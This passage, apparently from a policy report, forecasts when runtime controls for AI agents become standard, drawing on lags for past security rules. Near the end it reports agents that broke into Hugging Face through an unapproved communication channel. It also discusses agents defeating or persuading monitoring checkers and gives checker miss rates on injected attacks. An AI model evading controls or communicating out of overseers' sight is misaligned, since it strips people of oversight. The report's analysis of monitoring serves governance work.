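| Individual logins, file permissions | 1983 at the latest | 1982 at the latest | 1992, some US agencies | Year unknown | – | Unclear | Ordinary part of operating systems |
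| Laptop encryption | 2003 | 2000 | 2007, US agencies | 2013–2024 | – | Data thefts, then Microsoft | Default on most new Windows 11 installations |
| Checks on share orders | Before 2010 | Before 2010 | 2011 | Before 2010, much trading | – | Trading errors, then the SEC | Required of US brokers |
| Chip cards, US | 2011 | 1986 | 2015 | 2018 | – | Liability shift | Used for nearly all payments in person |
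| Multi-factor login | 2004 | 1989 at the latest | 2018, New York finance | 2019–2025 | 2023, GitHub | Ransomware, insurers and vendors | Compulsory for many administrators |
| HTTPS | 2004 | 1995 | 2016, US agencies | 2026 | – | Free certificates, then browsers | Chrome asks before opening other sites |
| Certificate logging | 2016 | 2015 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | Google's decision | Enforced in Chrome |
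| Bulk email authentication | 2017 | 2012 | 2018, US agencies | 2024 | 2024 | Google and Yahoo | Enforced at Gmail |
| Closed cloud storage | 2017 | 2018 | – | 2023 | – | Exposed files, then Amazon | Default for new Amazon storage |
| Crawler blocking | 1994 | 2024 | – | 2025 | – | AI crawlers, then Cloudflare | Default for new Cloudflare sites |
| Source address filtering | 2000 | 2000 | – | – | – | None strong enough | Voluntary |
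| Signed domain names | 2008 | 2011 | 2009, US agencies | – | – | A published attack | Mostly voluntary |
| Software attestations | 2021 | – | 2024 | – | – | SolarWinds | Optional since January 2026 |
| Seat-belt interlock | 1973 at the latest | 1973 | 1973 | 1973–1974 | 1973–1974 | Federal regulation | No longer required |

Two of these rules, individual logins and the checks on share orders, have no usable date for the default stage, which leaves thirteen. Their lags are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by almost a year. Where suppliers took several years to turn a control on, the last year counts, because by then more users had it. The default year for bulk email is 2024, when Gmail's refusals forced large senders to authenticate their mail. The interlock counts as unfinished because Congress ended it.

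This report counts closed storage and crawler blocking as finished, although each default covers only one company's customers. That test is looser than the report's definition of "standard", and it makes the lags look shorter.

| Rule | Years from written rule to default | Years from working tool to default |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate logging | 2 | 3 |
| Closed cloud storage | 6 | 5 |
| Chip cards | 7 | 32 |
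| Bulk email authentication | 7 | 12 |
| Laptop encryption | 21 | 24 |
| Multi-factor login | 21 | 36 |
| HTTPS | 22 | 31 |
| Crawler blocking | 31 | 1 |
| Software attestations | Withdrawn after 5 | No tool |
| Signed domain names | More than 18 | More than 15 |
| Source address filtering | More than 26 | More than 26 |
| Seat-belt interlock | More than 53 | More than 53 |
| Secrecy labels | More than 59 | More than 57 |

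### The median lag

Among the eight finished rules, the median lag is 14 years from the written rule and 18 years from the working tool. Both figures are too low because they leave out the five rules that are still unfinished or were withdrawn.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least until the end. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses that partial information, and *Survival Analysis Part I* explains how each patient contributes for as long as the researchers know that nothing has happened to them. Here the "event" is a rule becoming a default. If *n* rules are still waiting just before year *t*, and *d* of them become defaults in that year, the share still waiting is:

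S(t) = S(previous event) × (1 − d/n)

The calculation starts at 100%. For the lag from the written rule, it runs as follows.

| Year after writing | Still waiting (n) | Became defaults (d) | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 = 92% |
| 6 | 11 | 1 | 92% × 10/11 = 84% |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | 84% × 8/10 = 67% |
| 21 | 7 | 2 | 67% × 5/7 = 48% |
| 22 | 5 | 1 | 48% × 4/5 = 38% |
| 31 | 3 | 1 | 38% × 2/3 = 26% |

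The number of rules still waiting falls from 13 to 11 between the first two rows because one rule became a default and the White House withdrew another, the attestations, after five years. The withdrawn rule counts among those that had not succeeded by year 2, but not as a success. Signed domain names drop out of the count in the same way after year 18, and source address filtering after year 26.

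The share falls below half in year 21, so the median is 21 years instead of 14. For the lag from the working tool, with twelve rules, the share first falls below half in year 31:

11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 46%

So counting the unfinished rules raises the median from 18 to 31 years.

The simpler figures are sensitive to dropping a single case. Without certificate logging, the median for the finished rules rises from 14 to 21 years, and without HTTPS it falls to 7. The Kaplan–Meier medians look much steadier, staying at 21 or 22 years from the written rule and 31 or 32 from the tool whichever rule is dropped.

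That steadiness is partly luck. If laptop encryption and multi-factor login count from the year their roll-outs began, 50.3% of rules are still unfinished in year 15 and the median is 22 years. Dropping signed domain names then lowers the median to 15 years. With only thirteen cases, an approximate 95% interval for the median starts at 7 years and has no upper limit. The method also assumes that the unfinished rules had the same prospects as the others when they left the count, which is doubtful for a rule the government had just withdrawn.

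Four rules in the sample became defaults within seven years of being written, and the rest took more than twenty, so the median of 21 years does not describe a typical rule. Whether an agent control resembles the quick group matters more than the exact median. The early part of the estimate is also more useful for a forecast than the middle, and it implies that about a quarter of rules become defaults within five years of a working tool.

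### What finished and stalled rules had in common

The last five rows are the unfinished rules.

| Rule | Who pays for the control | Who could enforce it for others | Does the check need judgement? | What it breaks | Penalty for going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate logging | Certificate authorities | A few browser makers | No | Some internal sites | The certificate fails |
| Closed cloud storage | Amazon | Amazon | No | Files meant to be public | None |
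| Chip cards | Shops and banks | A few card networks | No | Little | Cost of fraud |
| Bulk email authentication | Senders | A few mail providers | No | Some mailing lists | Rejected mail |
| Laptop encryption | Microsoft, for new laptops | Microsoft | No | Little | Breach notices |
| Multi-factor login | Users, in time | Several vendors | No | Quick logins | Blocked account, lost insurance |
| HTTPS | Site owners | Four browser makers | No | Some local devices | A warning |
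| Crawler blocking | Cloudflare | Cloudflare, for its customers | Sometimes | A few real visits | None |
| Secrecy labels | Computer makers and buyers | The Pentagon, for its own purchases | Yes, to release information | Ordinary correspondence | Little |
| Source address filtering | Internet providers | Nobody central | No | Connections, if the list is wrong | None |
| Signed domain names | Domain owners | Registries, in part | No | The domain, if keys are wrong | None |
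| Software attestations | Suppliers | The government | Yes | Little | Lost sales or a lawsuit |
| Seat-belt interlock | Carmakers and drivers | The government | No | Starting the car | The car won't start |

Each of the eight finished rules had a company with both the power and a motive to turn the control on, or refuse those without it, on behalf of many others. The power is partly true by definition, since a control cannot become a default unless a supplier makes it one. But power was not enough for source address filtering, which router makers could have turned on but had no reason to.

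Controls were also adopted more readily when the people who paid for them benefited. Chip terminals protected the shops that bought them, whereas address filtering mostly protects other people's networks. HTTPS partly benefited the sites that paid for it, and it spread faster once Let's Encrypt had removed most of the cost.

An exact check seems useful but not enough. Seven of the eight finished rules can be checked without judgement, but so can three of the five unfinished ones. Disruption mattered most when it was frequent. The interlock annoyed drivers every day and secrecy labels interfered with ordinary messages, while most people never notice a missing certificate log.

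Of the five features, penalties are the weakest predictor. Amazon and Cloudflare changed their defaults without penalizing customers, and the two rules with perhaps the clearest government sanctions, the attestations and the interlock, did not last. Penalties worked better in private contracts, where the card networks did not have to answer to voters. But with thirteen rules and five features, one could find a pattern in almost any set of outcomes.

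### Estimates for five agent controls

The table gives this report's own estimates for agents that businesses in the United States and the European Union use through a commercial vendor's product. It leaves out agents that companies build from open models and run on their own machines. "Standard" still means that a control is on by default for most use, or required with a penalty for noncompliance.

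| Control | Likeliest years | Chance that it is standard by the end of that range | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and logging | 2027–2029 | 75% | Corporate customers, then the EU's logging duty |
| Sandbox and network limits, for coding agents | 2027–2029 | 70% | Vendors' defaults after an escape or leak |
| Approval or delay for irreversible actions | 2027–2030 | 60% | Hosting and payment companies after a costly mistake |
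| Data-flow rules | 2030–2034 | 25% | A large leak, and tools that block less legitimate work |
| Rules that depend on meaning, checked by a second model, for coding agents | 2027–2028 | 70% | Vendors' wish to remove approval prompts |

Most of these figures are far above the historical rate of 25% within five years, mainly because chip cards, HTTPS and multi-factor login had very long lags, having existed long before most companies wanted them. Agent vendors, by contrast, are building controls while customers are already having accidents. Adoption also usually sped up once a company that could enforce a rule announced it, taking about a year for Gmail's email rule, under two years for certificate logging and seven for chip cards. Going from 25% to about 70% is still a judgement, and readers who distrust it can move the figures back towards the historical rate.

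Identity and logging controls are the most likely to become standard because companies want the records for themselves and the controls hardly interfere with the agent. They were far from universal a year ago. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information about 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Ten provided detailed records of their actions, while twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a limit. The index did not involve testing the products, so some agents may keep records that their makers had not described.

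The 75% estimate covers giving an agent its own account and keeping a log inside the company, but not identifying the agent to outsiders. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a website could verify where they came from, and six agents used settings that made their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome user's. Signing requests mainly benefits the website, just as a network that filters addresses mainly benefits other networks. A 40% chance that signed requests become standard by the end of 2029 seems reasonable.

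Whether sandboxes become standard depends in large part on who configures them. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents. Users may leave a sandbox off to avoid the upkeep, but a vendor can spare them that work by running the agent on its own servers. ChatGPT Agent already runs in a virtual computer with limited network access, so the customer has nothing to install. The estimate covers only coding agents, for which sandboxes are most useful.

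Approval for irreversible actions already exists in part. Four of the agents in the index asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments and logins. Others let users bypass approval, as with HubSpot's agents, which require it by default but can run without it when triggered by an event. Human approval may therefore become less common while the protection spreads in another form, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway now applies to deletions. The service that holds the data can impose such a delay whatever agent the customer uses. The probability is only 60% because each service has to decide which of its actions are irreversible, and a delay doesn't suit urgent payments.

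Data-flow rules resemble the secrecy labels, the oldest unfinished rule in the sample. Protection against prompt injection still blocks too much legitimate work, and data-flow rules also need labels on the company's information and access to the agent's work at several points. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls common interfaces for these points the most valuable contribution the industry could make. Its author discloses belonging to an industry working group on the subject. The proposed design is easiest to build into a new agent. A company would add the checks to an existing agent in stages, and could add the last one, a check on the agent's plan, only if the agent software allows it.

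Anthropic has already made a second model that checks meaning a default, though this control might look like the least likely of the five because almost every finished rule in the sample had an exact check. In late October 2026 the company announced that auto mode, which uses such a model, would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans, extending it beyond the coding agent where it began. OpenAI has a similar mode. Vendors want this control because it removes interruptions, and Anthropic reports that organisations using it complete about 25% more code changes.

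The 70% applies only to the checker, not to reliable enforcement of the rules it checks. Anthropic had the testing company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary mistakes, so neither figure shows how often the checker would miss problems in normal use. Still, a bank would not accept a payment limit that failed even 1% of the time. An instruction to be tactful will probably remain a written rule, monitored by a checker that makes mistakes.

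Laws are more likely to speed up the adoption of logging than of any other control. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) notes that standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization deal mostly with management and risk processes, not rules that software could execute. Someone still has to decide which requirements to enforce with runtime checks, which to build into the system's design, and which to leave to a person. A regulator can ask for logs without making those decisions.

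Insurers are a less likely trigger before about 2029, because they have little reason to prevent losses they exclude. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. It argues that insurers should instead make good AI controls a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with security.

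### Arguments for a faster path

The best argument for earlier dates is the small number of companies involved. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 20 of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has belonged to a foundation in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and three other companies have board seats. If these companies agreed that agent software should warn users about unverified tools, most developers would get the warning with their next update.

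That would make the agent industry about as concentrated as the browser market. The comparison is imperfect because Chrome itself makes the connection it checks, while a model's developer may never know what a customer's tool does. For that reason, the companies that sell the agent program or host the tools are often better placed to install a control.

Agents are also spreading quickly. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* counted 177,436 agent tools published by developers between November 2024 and February 2026. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers (programs that offer tools to agents) about 15 months after its launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. If accidents increase with use, agent vendors will see the same range of failures in two years that browser makers saw in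 fifteen.

Accidents involving agents are already common. *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (Davison, 2026) reports that 95% of organisations in a survey of 298 computer infrastructure managers in the United States and Britain had experienced at least one such incident. Many of these incidents may have been small, but a single bad deletion led Railway to change its rule within days.

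Coding agents should also help runtime controls become standard, because they can write much of the software that connects a tool to a log or a policy engine. That work used to take a company months. The EHR Association's figure of 12,700 hours for hospital software might be much lower if agents did most of the work. The effort of deciding on the rules will not fall as quickly, because the people who know what a refund policy means still have to agree on it.

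### Arguments for a slower path

Rapid growth can also make weak designs harder to replace. Bucknall and colleagues warn that security becomes more expensive to add as more people depend on a protocol, and MCP already shows signs of this. Its March 2025 version introduced an optional way to control access to tools. In one study, 96.6% of the servers that used access control had a flaw in how they registered new programs. The November 2025 version introduced a better registration method but kept the old one for compatibility.

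A second problem involved local tools, which run on the user's own computer. In April 2026 a security company reported that MCP's official software passed commands from its configuration to the operating system without checking them, so anyone who could change the configuration could run their own commands. Anthropic replied that the design assumes the configuration is trustworthy and that developers of the host program must protect it. One proposed fix would have blocked every existing local tool from starting until its developer published a description in the required format.

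Runtime controls are even harder to impose on open models that companies run themselves. A vendor can change the default in its own product, but a company that runs both the model and the agent program on its own servers can remove any check. Seven of the 30 agents in the index had an open-source agent program. If businesses move much of their work to such agents, all the estimates could prove correct while a large share of agents still lacked the controls.

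Customers also want agents that stop less often. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about commands. The share of users with their own rules for skipping prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This demand led Anthropic to adopt a second model, but it could just as easily lead another vendor to offer fewer checks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these user rules, which closes one way around the control.

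Companies may respond to accidents by taking work away from agents instead of adding controls. The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted in May that 40% of enterprises would demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discovered only after an incident. An agent that can only read and advise has little need for a control such as a refund limit. Gartner also warned that strict controls on simple agents encourage employees to build their own agents without permission. The seat-belt interlock similarly led some drivers to bypass it.

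### Other published forecasts

Most published forecasts predict spending or accidents, not when a control will become standard. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on products to secure AI would grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Within that market, it expected gateway spending to rise from $251 million in 2026 to $429 million in 2027.

Sales are growing fast, but they are a poor measure of protection. Hospitals that bought encryption software did not report fewer data losses. Sales figures can also miss controls that spread for free. For example, Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code's individual and team subscribers for the extra text that the tool's checker processes.

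Gartner uses the term *guardian agents* for AI systems that supervise other agents and can block their actions. Guardian agents now receive less than 1% of companies' spending on agents, according to IT Brew's *guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), and Gartner expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028. Gartner (2025) had earlier forecast that they would make up at least 10–15% of the market by 2030. These forecasts are compatible with a 70% chance that a second model becomes standard for coding agents by the end of 2028, but they don't show how many agents the guardians would cover.

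Forecasters expect many accidents, which would push companies to adopt runtime controls. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of business applications built on generative AI would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. IDC (2025) expects that by 2030 up to 20% of the thousand largest companies will have faced lawsuits, large fines and dismissals of their technology chiefs because of poorly controlled agents. If IDC's forecast is even half right, the estimates for approval and data-flow rules are probably too low.

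Both firms have a commercial interest in these predictions because they sell advice to companies that worry about technology, and their customers include technology vendors. Gartner's May and August announcements also promote its conferences and do not explain how it produced the figures. The predictions are weak evidence of how many accidents will happen, but they indicate what buyers are hearing, and a warning that many executives read can itself lead to purchases.

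### Can thirteen old rules predict anything about agents?

A hand-picked sample can support almost any forecast. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes similar complaints about comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, which often rely on a single case and a possibly biased record of it. Thirteen cases are better than one, but these are not independent. Google was involved in at least four of the finished rules, so the sample partly reflects how one company behaved.

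The choice of rule within a case also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists seat belts among the examples of governance that protected the public without holding back innovation, while this report counts the interlock, a control for the same belts, as a failure. Both descriptions are fair, but they lead to different forecasts. The California report defends historical comparison as valid evidence, used in fields such as law and public health, but cautions that AI need not follow the path of older industries.

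Two cases from outside the sample give limited evidence that the slow group is not just a result of which rules the sample includes. Bucknall and colleagues studied four upgrades to the internet's basic protocols, of which two, HTTPS and signed domain names, are also in the sample. The other two are IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, and a method of verifying the routes that data takes between networks. Both have reached only about half of their possible coverage, IPv6 after 28 years. Adding IPv6 as an unfinished case raises the median time, counted from the written rule, from 21 to 22 years, though IPv6 isn't really a security rule.

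The comparison is better suited to a few modest conclusions than to predicting exact dates. Controls spread sooner when a supplier can install them for everyone and benefits from doing so, and they can be undone if they cause frequent disruption. Bucknall and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the spread of HTTPS, which they credit to free tools, changed defaults and government requirements.

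Another objection is that an AI agent might try to defeat a runtime control, whereas a web page never tried to defeat the browser's check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had found a way to communicate that nobody had approved. The precedents do include opponents who adapted, such as card thieves who moved to lost cards and online shops, and Anderson's panel even assumed that the program itself might be hostile. But the thieves did not become more intelligent every few months, as agents can. Bucknall and colleagues similarly note that people's weakness for scams changes slowly, while developers frequently replace the models behind agents, for better or worse.

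This affects how well a control works more than when it becomes standard. Vendors might install the same checker everywhere by 2028 and discover in 2029 that newer agents can persuade it to allow actions it should block. If the checker is a model from the same family as the agent, it may also share the agent's blind spots. According to IT Brew, Gartner's analysts want independent monitoring of the guardian agents too. A network limit outside the agent's reach is less exposed to persuasion, though an agent that is good at hacking may find a mistake in it. If controls fail often enough, companies could lose confidence in them and turn them off, which would return them to an earlier stage. The sample includes very few cases of this.

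### Dated signs that would change the estimates

The percentages in the last column are again this report's own, and refer to the chances in the table of five controls.

| Date | Sign | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | Anthropic has made auto mode the default for large organisations | Meaning-based checks rise from 70% to 80%; without the change, they fall to 60% |
| End of 2027 | MCP drops the older method of registering programs | Identity and logging rise from 75% to 80% |
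| End of 2027 | A ruling or settlement in California's case against OpenAI names the missing controls | Sandboxes rise from 70% to 80% |
| End of 2027 | The White House makes NIST's overlays for agents compulsory for federal agencies | Identity and sandboxes each rise by 5 points |
| January 2028 | The EU's logging duty for high-risk uses has taken effect | Identity and logging rise to 85%; after another delay, they fall to 65% |
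| Mid-2028 | Several large insurers refuse companies that lack a particular agent control | Approval or delay rises from 60% to 75%, if that is the control |
| End of 2028 | A major vendor turns on data-flow rules that cost its agents less than 5% of their tasks | Data-flow rules rise from 25% to 50% |
| End of 2028 | No major hosting or payment company has added a delay or approval for agents' irreversible actions since 2026 | Approval or delay falls from 60% to 40% |

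Some of these signs could follow from the same event, so adding their effects together could overstate the evidence. A single very expensive accident could bring a lawsuit, a new insurance condition and a changed default within a few months. The insurance condition would then add little evidence beyond the accident itself.
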